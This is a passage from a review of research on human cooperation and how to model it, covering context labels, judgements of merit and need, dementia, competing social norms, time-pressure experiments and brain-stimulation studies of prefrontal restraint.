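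This is hard to explain if the label only sets the initial expectation. Suppose the Community name has the same effect on a player's expectations as having seen 8 out of 10 people cooperate, and the Wall Street name the same effect as having seen 5 out of 10. If a player under each name then sees 3 out of 10 people cooperate, their expectations become 11/20 and 8/20, or 55% and 40%. The gap has halved from 30 percentage points to 15. Conditional cooperation could maintain a gap, because members of cooperative groups have better experiences. But in Zurich the first-round predictions were almost the same, at 11.0 and 11.2 points, so there was hardly any initial gap to maintain.

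The name may instead have changed how people reacted to disappointment. The difference in contributions could also be due to chance. Each name was used in only two sessions, and everyone in a session learned from the same pool of people, so one session that started well could have raised the average for its name. The comparison of average contributions treated participants as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

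Labels may also affect how far people act on their preferences. In the single game, generosity in the first task correlated with contributions at 0.64 under the Community name but only 0.21 under the Wall Street name. However, this difference was no longer reliable once the analysis included predictions about others.

In *Neural implementation of computational mechanisms underlying the continuous trade-off*, Pisauro, Fouragnan and colleagues (2022) modelled how people combine a starting tendency with what they learn about a partner. In their game, two players each choose a position on a line, and a target then appears at random. The nearer player wins, and the reward is larger the closer that player is to the target. If each player stands in the middle of their own half, the target is on average an eighth of the line away from the nearer player. If both stand in the centre, the average distance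 doubles and they earn less together. Players in the 27 pairs followed their partner towards the centre and back. The best model combined the risks and rewards of the situation with a continually updated estimate of the partner's cooperativeness.

"Context" has a different meaning in the experiment by Pisauro and colleagues, who changed the payoffs so that players shared the reward in one condition and the loser paid a penalty in another. A purely selfish player would also respond to this change. To show that people respond to a context cue itself, experimenters have to keep the payoffs the same, as the experiments with labels do.

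### Judging who deserves help

A label describes the whole game, but many cues concern a particular person. Bas and colleagues studied how people judge from such cues whether someone deserves or needs help, and whether these judgements predict generosity. They start from an equation for the tendency of person J to judge that someone deserves help (or needs it):

tendency to say yes = S₁C₁ + S₂C₂ + … + bias

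Each C is a cue, such as a pained expression or an act of kindness, and each S is J's sensitivity to that cue. Someone with high sensitivity distinguishes sharply between people. The bias is J's tendency to say yes regardless of the cues, so someone with a high bias sees almost everyone as deserving.

To measure these quantities, the researchers showed participants in a brain scanner 64 photographs of people in everyday and dramatic scenes. Participants had two seconds to answer whether the person deserved help, needed help or, as a control question, was using both hands. Answers varied widely among the 44 participants with usable data. One said 33% of the people pictured deserved help, and another said 81%. A separate group of 50 people had answered the same questions online, and the researchers used the share who said yes as the strength of the cue in each photograph.

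The researchers fed these cues into an evidence accumulation model, where the cues determine the drift towards "yes" or "no". The average sensitivity to merit was 2.84 and the average bias was 0.33. With these values, a photograph whose share of yes answers is 25 points above average has a drift of 2.84 × 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.04, a fairly clear yes. A photograph 25 points below average has a drift of −0.38, a hesitant no. A participant with the same bias but a sensitivity of only 1 would have drifts of 0.58 and 0.08, and would lean towards yes for both photographs.

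Sensitivity and bias were almost uncorrelated for merit (0.10), which supports treating them as separate parameters. The biases for merit and need correlated at 0.73. People who readily see need may also readily see merit, but a general tendency to answer yes could produce the same correlation. Sensitivity here measures agreement with the online group rather than accuracy, so someone with firm but unusual views about who deserves help would get a low score.

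Participants did the giving task described earlier an average of 303 days later, with three partners. One partner had behaved well towards someone else in an earlier game, one had behaved badly, and participants knew nothing about the third. The partner's need varied from trial to trial, with either about a 20% or about an 80% chance of having to hold a hand in ice water afterwards. The partner could use each dollar received to lower that chance by 10 percentage points. Participants had tried the ice water themselves, so they knew how much it hurt.

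Merit and need both increased generosity. Among the 28 participants with usable data, the share of generous choices rose from 24% for an undeserving partner in little need to 44% for a deserving partner in great need. The two effects did not reliably interact, and people who responded strongly to one cue did not necessarily respond strongly to the other.

Participants' sensitivity and bias in perceiving merit both correlated with measures of generosity, but neither parameter for need did. Merit sensitivity correlated at 0.51 with the extra generosity towards the deserving partner. With only 25 people in the comparison, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.14 and 0.75. Merit bias correlated at 0.50 with the overall weight on the partner's payoff, but it did not reliably predict how often participants chose generously.

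Need itself clearly affected generosity, so this null result concerns only differences in how people perceived it. It may come from the small sample, since a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant with 25 people. Bas and colleagues also suggest that need was too obvious in the photographs, one of which showed a person with a knife to their throat, while merit usually took some inference. The giving task may have added to the problem because it displayed need as a percentage, which left participants little to perceive.

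During scanning, people with higher merit sensitivity had more activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that is often active when people think about others' minds. This activity also predicted how much merit changed the weight they gave to their partner's payoff. The researchers decided to test this second link after seeing the earlier results, and they used the same 25 people, so it should stay out of a model for now. Splitting perception into bias and sensitivity is useful even without that link, because the two parameters predict different behaviour.

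### When people stop using context

Brain disease can show what happens when a person no longer adapts to the situation. Frontotemporal dementia is a group of progressive diseases that damage the frontal and temporal lobes. Patients may make hurtful remarks, treat strangers like close friends or ignore etiquette. Agustín Ibañez and Facundo Manes proposed the social context network model in 2012 to explain such changes in the behavioural variant of the disease, which mainly affects the front of the brain. In their model, frontal regions track the current context and use it to predict what will happen, while temporal regions store learned links between contexts and their meaning. The insula, a fold of cortex between them, combines outside information with signals from the body. A patient with damage to this network would recognise a joke but not notice that it is out of place at a funeral.

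If this is right, patients should do worst on tasks that depend on context and better on questions about general rules. Baez, Herrera, Ibañez, Manes and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in patients with other conditions in *Contextual Social Cognition Impairments in Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder*. They compared 30 healthy people with 15 people who had schizophrenia and 15 who had bipolar disorder. Both groups of patients had difficulty with tasks based on everyday situations, including judging emotions from filmed conversations and telling deliberate from accidental harm. They did as well as the healthy participants on 20 yes-or-no questions about social norms.

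This suggests that someone can know a norm without being able to apply it in the right situation. But the tasks with more context were also more demanding, and both patient groups had weaker memory and reasoning than the healthy participants. Twenty yes-or-no questions may also be too easy to reveal a modest loss of knowledge. None of these patients had dementia, so the study supports the general idea more than it supports the explanation of frontotemporal dementia.

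In *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, Rouse, Binney and colleagues (2024) argue that social behaviour requires people to know what other people, signals and situations mean, and to control how they use that knowledge. To comfort a crying grandchild, for example, a grandparent has to recognise the child, understand the tears and know what grandparents do. A person with dementia who has lost this knowledge might hug a stranger's child even if their self-control is intact.

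Their main evidence is that social behaviour changes about as often in semantic dementia as in the behavioural variant. Semantic dementia mainly damages the front of the temporal lobes, and patients gradually lose their understanding of words, objects and people. In this account, that loss of knowledge explains most of their social problems, while patients with the behavioural variant have earlier and greater trouble with control. The damage often spreads to both areas, so studies of dementia alone cannot show how much each contributes. Surgery for epilepsy causes more limited damage, but patients who have lost the front of only one temporal lobe usually have mild problems with knowledge and none of the striking social changes, possibly because the other side compensates.

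The two accounts overlap, since both give a role to stored knowledge and to frontal regions. Researchers could separate them by asking the same patients what a signal means and what would be appropriate in a given setting, then observing what they do when the setting changes. Patients who have lost knowledge should fail the first question and also struggle with concepts unrelated to people. Patients who have lost only the use of context should answer both questions correctly but behave the same way in every setting. In the cue equation, losing knowledge would resemble a fall in sensitivity, because the cue would no longer mean anything to the person. Losing the use of context would leave the judgement intact but weaken its influence on the choice. A model of cooperation should keep these steps separate if it is meant to reproduce both kinds of failure.

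### Choosing between norms

More than one norm can apply in some situations. A diner is expected to pay in a restaurant, but offering to pay for dinner at a friend's house would be rude. Zoh and colleagues call these an exchange norm and a communal norm, and consider two friends eating in a restaurant. Separate bills seem natural if they have brought work documents, but if one has brought the other a birthday card, paying for both seems better.

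Zoh and colleagues propose that the lateral prefrontal cortex represents norms such as these, and that regions further forward decide how much influence each should have. Each norm recommends an action with some degree of reliability, which depends on the cues. The brain then averages the recommendations and gives more weight to the more reliable one. A simple version weights each norm by one divided by the variance of its prediction:

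V = (V₁/σ₁² + V₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the exchange norm gives separate bills a value of +2 with a variance of 1, and the communal norm gives them −2 with a variance of 4. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the result is +1.2, which favours separate bills. If a birthday card reduces the variance of the communal norm to 0.5, its weight rises to two thirds and the result becomes −0.67, which counts against them.

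Zoh and colleagues also consider a version in which people follow only the stronger norm instead of averaging the two. Experimenters could compare these versions in a public goods game with mixed cues, where people can choose any contribution. If one norm is to give 20 units and the other is to give nothing, averaging predicts intermediate contributions, while following the stronger norm predicts that each person will give close to 20 or close to nothing. The group average could be the same in both cases, so the test needs repeated choices from each person.

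Zoh and colleagues say there is little direct evidence for their proposal. Most experiments involve a single norm, so participants don't have to choose between norms. In one repeated public goods game, activity at the very front of the brain tracked how much the group could still gain from future rounds, but this could reflect planning as easily as a choice between norms. There is better behavioural evidence that norms depend on relationships. Children aged four to five think everyone is equally obliged to help one another, while children aged six to seven and adults think friends have a greater duty to help than strangers do. A modeller can therefore include several norms without assigning the choice between them to a particular brain region.

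### Three routes from cue to choice

A context cue can change the expected behaviour of others, the weights on the payoffs, or the norm that seems to apply. One formula has a place for all three:

V(action) = expected U(action) + γ × N(action)

U is the weighted sum of payoffs and fairness, averaged over what the other player might do. N is how appropriate the action is in this context, and γ is how much the person cares about acting appropriately.

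| Route | What the cue changes | Effect when the other player has no choice | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The probability that the other player cooperates | None | The same game with the other player's move known |
| Weights | w_self, w_other and w_fair in U | The effect remains and depends on the amounts | Choices over many different amounts in each context |
| Norm | N, the appropriateness of each action | The effect remains if the cue changes what is appropriate | Ratings of appropriateness from separate participants |

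To test the belief route, an experimenter can also tell everyone the true rate of cooperation among earlier players. If a label changes behaviour only by changing expectations, its effect should shrink or disappear once people have the same reliable information.

Weights and norms are harder to separate, because both can make a person more generous towards a passive recipient. Varying the stakes can help. If a cue raises w_other by 0.2, it adds 2 to the value of giving the partner $10 and 4 to the value of giving $20. A simple norm of helping the partner adds the same bonus to both. But a norm's bonus may also grow with the stakes, so it is better to measure the norm directly.

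Krupka and Weber (2013) developed a way to do this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. Participants rate how appropriate each possible action is and earn money if their rating matches other participants' ratings, which gives them a reason to report the shared view instead of their own. These ratings, together with the money at stake, predicted how giving changed between several versions of the dictator game. The importance of norms and of money stayed fairly constant across experiments, which suggests that the situation had mostly changed N, not the other weights.

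Bas and colleagues' results look like evidence for the weight route, since a partner's merit and need changed all three fitted weights. Beliefs about the partner's next move cannot explain this, because the partner had no move to make. But the researchers did not measure norms. Participants may have followed a rule that good behaviour deserves a reward, and in a model without a norm term, the effect of that rule would appear as a change in the weights. Appropriateness ratings for each type of partner would help decide between these explanations.

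A context-sensitive evidence accumulation model implements the weight route by giving each weight a baseline and adding a change for each cue. For the weight on the partner's payoff, this is

w_other(context) = w_other + Δ_merit + Δ_need

and the same applies to w_self, w_fair and a constant for the general attraction of accepting a proposal. The resulting value is the drift. In Bas and colleagues' results, merit and need both lowered the weight on a participant's own payoff and raised the weight on the partner's. Merit raised the weight on fairness, however, while need lowered it.

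This difference matters more than it may seem. Take baseline weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.35 for self, other and fairness, close to the averages in the experiment, and measure money in tens of dollars relative to the default of $20 each. Suppose that either cue lowers w_self by 0.1 and raises w_other by 0.2, and that merit raises w_fair by 0.1 while need lowers it by 0.1. The sizes of these changes are invented, but their directions follow the results. With thresholds at +1 and −1 and the same noise as before, the model predicts these probabilities of a generous choice:

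| Proposal | Generous choice | Baseline | High merit | High need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 for self, $35 for partner | Accept | 9% | 12% | 24% |
| $35 for self, $13 for partner | Refuse | 24% | 46% | 26% |

In this example, need mainly makes people willing to let the partner end up ahead, and merit mainly stops them from profiting at the partner's expense. A model with a single "generosity" setting that rises with either cue would not capture this difference.

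Bas and colleagues kept the thresholds and the starting point of the accumulation the same in all conditions. If a deserving partner made people more cautious, or made them lean towards one answer before seeing the amounts, the model could only have captured this as a change in the weights. A modeller who has response times should therefore also fit versions in which the cue changes the threshold or the starting point, and check which version best predicts choices not used for fitting.

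## Hurried and delayed decisions: is selfishness or cooperation the default?

A modeller can give an agent a default by moving the starting point of its evidence accumulation towards one threshold, but must decide whether that default should be selfish or cooperative. Researchers have tested which default people have mainly by making some decide quickly and others wait.

### Two views of the default

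Both views assume that a fast, intuitive process suggests a response and that slower deliberation can override it. According to self-control accounts, the intuitive response is selfish because a person's own gain is immediate and tempting, so cooperating takes restraint, as dieting does. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) describes experiments in which people who had to keep digits in memory showed less self-control when choosing between cake and fruit salad. If cooperation takes the same kind of effort, people who are hurried, tired or distracted should cooperate less.

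David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued the opposite in 2012, in what became known as the social heuristics hypothesis (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). As Cone and Rand explain in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014), people mostly deal with partners they will meet again, who can reward or punish them. Cooperation usually benefits them under those conditions, so it becomes a habit that they carry over into one-off, anonymous games. If they stop to think, they notice that this game is different and that they would gain more by being selfish.

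The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows when such a habit would form. Suppose a partner cooperates until betrayed and never again afterwards. A player who defects gains 2 units once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If δ is the chance that another round follows, cooperating pays when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

In a one-shot experiment δ is 0, so a player who deliberates and cares only about money will defect. Under the hypothesis, not everyone is intuitively cooperative, because people whose daily lives have not rewarded cooperation should develop selfish habits. Deliberation should not change what these people do in a one-shot game.

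### The first experiments

Rand, Greene and Nowak used a four-person public goods game with a doubled pot. Some participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. In the version with students, who had $4 each, contributions were 15.31 percentage points higher under time pressure. This figure excludes everyone who broke their time limit, which was about half of the hurried participants. With everyone included, the students gave 49.4% of their money under time pressure and 40.8% after a delay, a difference of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.84 to 19.00). *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* (Rand, 2017) combined this experiment with a similar one online and found a difference of 6.0 points for all participants (interval 1.1 to 10.9).

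Other teams soon disputed this finding. Tinghög and colleagues ran five experiments, kept all participants in the analysis and found no overall effect of time pressure on cooperation. Rand's group then found the effect again in a larger sample, but only among people who had never played this kind of economic game. The social heuristics hypothesis can explain this, since experienced players may have learned that cooperating earns them less in experiments.

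Cone and Rand tested a related prediction with 751 online workers. Half read the usual description of a group with a common project, and the other half read that they were competing against three opponents. The payoffs were the same. Time pressure increased contributions in the competitive version (p = 0.014) but had no reliable effect in the usual one (p = 0.375). Cone and Rand suggest that many of the workers already knew the usual wording, and that the unfamiliar wording brought back their everyday habit of cooperating. The result also counts against the idea that hurried people follow whatever norm the description suggests, because the competitive wording should then have made them more selfish. But the experiment varied the wording and not the participants' experience, so it tests the role of experience only indirectly.

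### Combining 67 studies

Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. It distinguished pure cooperation, where giving cannot increase the giver's payoff, from strategic cooperation, where it might. A trustee who returns money in a one-shot trust game cooperates purely. An investor who sends money may be cooperating strategically, because the trustee might send back more. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that deliberation will reduce only pure cooperation, and the results were consistent with this. When experimenters promoted intuition, pure cooperation was 17.3% higher in relative terms, or about 6 percentage points, while strategic cooperation did not differ significantly.

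Capraro finds weaknesses in every method the studies used. Memorising digits can interfere with the decision itself. Telling people to trust their intuition may lead them to do what they think an intuitive person would do. Tiring people out with a demanding task may not weaken their self-control, since the effect may vanish after correction for publication bias. In studies with time limits, participants can usually read the instructions at their own pace, so they may deliberate before the clock starts, and even 10 seconds is long compared with a first reaction. Finding no effect of time pressure is therefore only weak evidence against a very fast default.

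### The replication in 21 laboratories

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the student experiment with 3,596 participants at 21 laboratories in 12 countries. Rand advised on the design, and each laboratory registered its plan in advance. Among all participants, those under time pressure gave on average 0.37 points less than those who had to wait, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. Results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance.

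In the replication, time pressure lowered contributions by 2.19 points among the 2,000 participants who had never taken part in anything similar, although the social heuristics hypothesis predicts the largest increase in this group. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game made little difference (−0.64 points).

Among participants who obeyed their time limit, however, contributions were 10.37 points higher under time pressure. This analysis excluded 65.9% of the hurried participants but only 7.5% of those who had to wait.

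Excluding more people from one condition than the other can make time pressure appear to affect giving when it doesn't. Suppose a third of people are quick deciders who give 70%, and the rest are slow deciders who give 55%, whatever instructions they receive. The average is 60% in both conditions. If the researchers drop everyone who misses the time limit, only the quick deciders remain in the hurried group, which then averages 70%. Almost anyone can wait 10 seconds, so the delayed group still contains both types and averages 60%. The 10-point difference between the groups would come entirely from the exclusions.

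Some earlier studies found that people who decided quickly gave more. This does not show that cooperation is the default, because people also decide quickly when they have a strong preference, and in a game where most people prefer to give, most of those quick decisions will be generous.

### Rand's reply

Rand argued that including people who missed the time limit hides a real effect, because time pressure had not worked on them. If it had no effect on the 65.9% who were late, the overall difference is only 34.1% of the effect on everyone else. Dividing the upper end of the overall difference's confidence interval by this share gives 1.86 / 0.341 = 5.45, so time pressure could raise cooperation by up to 5.45 points. But the lower end gives −2.60 / 0.341 = −7.6, so time pressure could also reduce cooperation by up to 7.6 points. Even an increase of 5.45 points would not account for the full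 difference among people who obeyed the limit, because the lower end of that difference's confidence interval is 6.2 points.

Rand suggested that missing the time limit may have made people less cooperative. The replication had added a visible countdown on his advice. Participants could still change their answer after it reached zero, and they may have felt confused or annoyed, or started to deliberate. Lateness would have had to lower late participants' contributions by about 6 points to cancel out a true increase of 10.37 points among those who answered in time. Rand acknowledged he thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

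He also checked whether the people who obeyed the limit were a more cooperative type. If they were, controlling for traits such as trust and experience should have shrunk the difference, but it rose slightly, to 11.8 points. Laboratories with a larger overall effect also tended to show a larger increase when they excluded late participants, though this correlation (0.36) comes from only 21 laboratories and could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Deliberately selecting cooperative people produced the opposite pattern (a correlation of −0.56). These results weaken the case that selection on the measured traits explains the difference, but people may differ in ways that nobody measured.

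### Getting people to obey the limit

A better solution is to design the experiment so that few people respond late. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let 935 people in the United Kingdom practise with the response slider before they read about the game. Anyone who broke the time limit lost the chance to earn money from the game. About 90% complied under time pressure and 93% in the delay condition, so excluding the rest hardly changed the results.

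Each participant read one of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Understood the dilemma | Effect of time pressure on contributions (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short, as in the original online study | 43% | +7.44 points (−0.22 to 15.10) |
| Long, with formulas and worked examples | 32% | −0.49 points (−7.93 to 6.95) |
| Short, with an on-screen calculator | 51% | +4.75 points (−2.81 to 12.32) |

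Isler and colleagues had expected the long instructions to make everyone deliberate, which would remove the effect of the time limit. They regard the result with the short instructions as the first independent evidence that time pressure increases cooperation, and a rank-based test supports them (p = 0.025). The evidence is still modest, because the confidence interval for the short instructions includes zero, and the average difference across all three versions is about 4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 8.3. The gap between the short and long instructions could also be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that long instructions suppress intuition.

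With the short instructions, the effect was clearest among participants who understood that the game was a social dilemma. This makes sense if people cooperate less after deliberating because they realize that selfishness pays. But the large replication had found no effect among people who understood the game, although most of its hurried participants answered after the deadline.

### Combining 82 experiments

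In 2020 another team published a meta-analysis of 82 experiments with 29,315 people. It covered only one-shot games in which players choose at the same time, and it included participants who had not followed the instructions. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points (p = 0.005), about a third of the main effect in Rand's 2016 analysis.

Most of this increase came from six experiments in which researchers told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason. Their effects were about 15 points larger than those of time pressure. Without them, the overall effect was 1 point (p = 0.076), and the results of the remaining experiments varied much less. The social heuristics hypothesis does not explain why this method should work so much better than the others. Participants may have assumed that an emotional decision is supposed to be generous.

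Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, responded to a draft of this analysis with his own meta-analysis of 91 experiments. He argued that the other team had missed the effect because it left out games in which players move in turn. The team added those games and still found no reliable effect once it removed the six emotion experiments. Experiments in which more people obeyed the instructions did not produce larger effects either, which weakens the argument that participants who answered late explain the null results.

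A true effect of 1 point remains possible, but a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect this small would make little difference in most simulations. The pooled data do not support a selfish default either, since they do not show that hurried or distracted people cooperated less. But one experiment found that time pressure reduced cooperation among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, and some others found that tired people gave less in dictator games.

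### Self-preservation as the default

In the final version of his review, Capraro proposes that intuition favours self-preservation rather than cooperation or selfishness. Hurried people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially if they could put themselves at risk by doing so), and dislike ending up worse off than others.

This would explain why the effects differ between games. Margoni, Nava and colleagues (2026), in *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, summarise meta-analyses in which intuition led adults to offer more in the ultimatum game and to reject low offers more often. It had no reliable average effect on altruism, trust or trustworthiness. Someone who wants to avoid harm might offer more to prevent a rejection, and might also refuse a bad deal.

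A modeller could represent part of this as an increase in α, the dislike of being behind. If hurry raises a person's α from 0.6 to 1, they reject any ultimatum game offer below 33% of the money, up from 27%. Their gifts as a dictator don't change, because a dictator who keeps at least half is never behind. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with β at 0.6, they cooperate only if they are at least 86% sure that the other player will, up from 80%. Cooperation should therefore fall under time pressure, but the pooled experiments show no such fall. A higher α can explain the rejections, but not behaviour across all the games.

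### Hurried and patient children

Adults have had decades to form habits, so children can help to show when a default appears. Margoni and colleagues randomly assigned 537 children aged 3 to 10 in Milan to answer either within 10 seconds or after waiting at least 10 seconds. About 95% of the hurried children answered in time. All the children played with candies instead of money. In the public goods game, a child could put zero, two or four candies in a shared bowl. Other tasks measured giving, reactions to unfair offers, honesty and moral judgement. The other players were fictitious, but the children believed they were real.

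The researchers combined children's choices about cooperation, giving, honesty and accepting low offers into a prosociality score. At age 3, hurried children scored 0.66 higher than those who had to wait. The gap shrank by about 0.11 a year, which would close it at around age 9. It shrank mainly because children who had time to think became more prosocial with age, while hurried children's scores showed no reliable trend. Deliberation therefore did not make older children more selfish, contrary to what a simple conflict between kind impulses and selfish reasoning would suggest.

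The results for individual tasks were less uniform. The largest effect at age 3 was on honesty, with hurried children 41 percentage points less likely to tell a lie that would earn them more candies. The effect on cooperation was small and uncertain, and there was no reliable effect on giving. Hurried children also became less honest with age, a change not visible in the stable combined score.

The youngest children may have been more honest under time pressure because lying takes some thought. Waiting ten seconds in front of a pile of candies might also make a three-year-old more selfish, so the difference could come from the wait rather than a generous first impulse. The study had no group without a time limit, which would have helped to separate these explanations. It was also not preregistered, and it compared different children at each age. The study supports a possible developmental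 path for a model of children, but it does not establish a default for adults.

### Putting a default into a model

Even a reliable effect of time pressure would not reveal the default by itself. In an evidence accumulation model, time pressure usually lowers the thresholds. The table shows how often an agent cooperates when the payoffs favour selfishness (a drift of −0.5). The thresholds are +1 (cooperate) and −1 (defect) without time pressure, and +0.5 and −0.5 with it.

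| Starting point | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (selfish default) | 16% | 13% |
| 0 (no default) | 27% | 38% |
| +0.3 (cooperative default) | 42% | 71% |

Time pressure raises cooperation from 27% to 38% in the agent without a default, but only because its choices become more random. An experimenter who saw this increase might wrongly conclude that the agent was intuitively cooperative.

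A difference of zero can also be misleading. Suppose half the population matches the first row of the table and the other half mirrors it, with a starting point of +0.3 and a drift of +0.5. Time pressure lowers cooperation from 16% to 13% in the selfish half and raises it from 84% to 87% in the other. Average cooperation stays at 50%, even though everyone has a default. The 2018 work on biased sequential sampling found this pattern in dictator games, where time pressure made prosocial people more generous and selfish people more selfish.

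For adults, a rule that makes every agent cooperative under time pressure, or every agent selfish, therefore belongs in grade E. The developmental result belongs in grade D until another team replicates it with a preregistered design. A modeller who needs a default can give each agent its own starting point, centred on zero across the population, and estimate the spread of these starting points from choices and response times. Measuring the same people with and without time pressure helps distinguish a starting point from a strong preference, since both can produce quick, generous choices.

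The model should then reproduce the results of the replication in 21 laboratories. About two thirds of the hurried agents should miss the time limit. The average difference in giving between hurried and delayed agents should be close to zero with everyone included and about 10 points after the late agents are dropped. If the model produces the 10-point difference only when time pressure makes agents more cooperative, it probably lacks a realistic link between how quickly people decide and how much they give.

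## What brain imaging and stimulation say about restraint

Self-control accounts of cooperation often claim that the lateral prefrontal cortex holds selfish impulses in check. If this is true, modellers have a reason to build a separate component that stops selfish acts. Imaging alone cannot establish the claim, because inferring restraint from brain activity is a reverse inference, so brain stimulation provides better evidence.

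### Accepting unfair offers

The left and right dorsolateral prefrontal cortices become more active when responders in the ultimatum game face an unfair offer. They might be restraining either the urge to reject the offer or the temptation to take the money. Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, tested these explanations with 52 responders. Before the game, 19 received 15 minutes of slow magnetic pulses over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, suppressing activity there for several minutes afterwards. Another 17 received the pulses on the left, to control for side effects such as discomfort, and 16 received sham stimulation.

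The players divided 20 Swiss francs, and the lowest possible offer was 4. Responders accepted this offer 44.7% of the time after stimulation on the right, compared with 14.7% after stimulation on the left and 9.3% after sham stimulation. All three groups rated the offer equally unfair. When a computer had picked the offer at random, so rejecting it would not punish anyone for greed, acceptance averaged 67% and did not differ reliably between the groups.

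Knoch and colleagues concluded that the right side helps people resist the temptation to accept unfair offers. The groups were small, and the comparison between right and left only just reached significance (p = 0.049). In a follow-up, *Studying the Neurobiology of Social Interaction with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2007), Knoch, Nitsche and colleagues used a weak electric current instead of magnetic pulses and again found that people punished unfair offers less.

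The result does not require a mechanism that stops impulses. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting 4 francs while the proposer keeps 16 is worth 4 − 12α, so a responder rejects the offer if α is above one third. If stimulation lowers α from 0.5 to 0.3, the responder accepts. The payoff gap is still 12 francs, so the offer can seem just as unfair as before. But the formula would need an extra term for the proposer's intentions, because α applies equally to human and random offers.

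Response times are also ambiguous. After stimulation on the right, people accepted unfair offers almost as quickly as fair ones, while the other groups took much longer. Knoch and colleagues saw this as a sign that people were not resisting temptation, but a large enough fall in α would also make acceptance fast. *An Eye for an Eye* describes a similar experiment in which people normally rejected unfair offers faster than they accepted them, and stimulation reversed this. This could mean rejection is the default, the opposite of what Knoch and colleagues proposed.

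### The same stimulation with opposite effects

Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation*, found that increasing activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex does not make people more generous in every situation. This is evidence against the idea that the region is a general brake on selfishness. They passed a weak current through it while participants shared money with a partner. One direction of current is thought to make neurons more excitable, and the other less. The participants were female students in Switzerland, according to Live Science's *Zapping the Brain Makes People Obey Social Norms*.

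People shared 10–25% of the money when their partner could not punish them and 40–50% when the partner could. Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms* reports that raising excitability with brain stimulation increased transfers under the threat of punishment by 33.5%, and lowering it reduced them by 22.7%. Without the threat, both effects reversed. The study's abstract, quoted in Bownds's (2013) *Our sense of fairness changes with weak electric stimulation*, adds that stimulation did not change what people believed the norm required or how much punishment they expected.

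A change in one weight could produce both effects. Suppose a person with 100 units can give either 10 or 50. Without punishment, giving 50 costs them 40 more and brings the partner 40 more. If the partner would respond to the smaller gift by destroying 60 of the giver's units, the giver ends with 30 after giving 10 and with 50 after giving 50. The value of giving 50 instead of 10 is therefore

- without punishment: −40 × w_self + 40 × w_other
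- with punishment: +20 × w_self + 40 × w_other

Raising w_self makes the larger gift less attractive when there is no threat and more attractive when there is one. In this account, higher excitability increases attention to one's own earnings, and people give more under threat because doing so leaves them with more money.

Some correlational evidence links the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to fairness under threat of punishment. *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance* (Gianotti, Nash and colleagues, 2018) found that resting activity in this region distinguished people who are fair only under threat from people who are never fair. People who are fair without a threat differed from both groups in the right temporoparietal junction instead.

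But the explanation does not fit the first experiment. Suppressing the region made Knoch and colleagues' responders take the money, as if w_self had risen, whereas lowering its excitability made Ruff and colleagues' participants give more voluntarily, as if w_self had fallen. Changing w_self in one direction therefore cannot reproduce both results, though both could be correct, since the two teams used different methods and may have affected different parts of the region.

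### More direct tests of the brake

Zinchenko, Savelo and Klucharev (2021), in *Role of the prefrontal cortex in prosocial and self-maximization motivations*, tested whether the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex restrains selfishness or generosity. They disrupted this region in 23 people and a visual area in 23 others. Participants played the dictator game and a "generosity game", in which their own share was fixed at 6 units and they chose how much their partner received. If the region restrains selfishness, disrupting it should reduce giving in the dictator game and leave the generosity game unchanged, whereas if it restrains generosity, giving should increase in both.

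People gave an average of 4.99 units in the dictator game after prefrontal disruption and 4.63 after the control stimulation, and the generosity game showed no reliable difference. These results partly support the idea that the prefrontal cortex restrains generosity. The reported p-value for the dictator game, below 0.0001, is misleading because the test treated thousands of choices by 46 people as independent. If people's average gifts had a standard deviation of 1.5 units, two groups of 23 would differ by at least 0.36 units about four times in ten by chance.

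Researchers can also test whether the right lateral prefrontal cortex restrains selfishness by asking people to obey a rule that costs them money. Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, told 103 participants to put every ball on a screen into a box of one colour, even when the other box paid more. When obeying cost them or another person money, participants with lowered excitability in this region obeyed 52% of the time, compared with 32% for those with raised excitability. If the region restrained selfishness, lowering its excitability should have made people obey less often.

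When the same participants could divide money freely, those with lowered excitability were the more selfish of the two stimulated groups. Gross and colleagues suggest that the region helps people weigh a rule against their own goals. Their evidence is limited, because neither group differed significantly from the sham group and they left 36 people who always obeyed out of the rule-following figures. Their result for free choices also goes in the opposite direction to what Ruff and colleagues found for voluntary giving.

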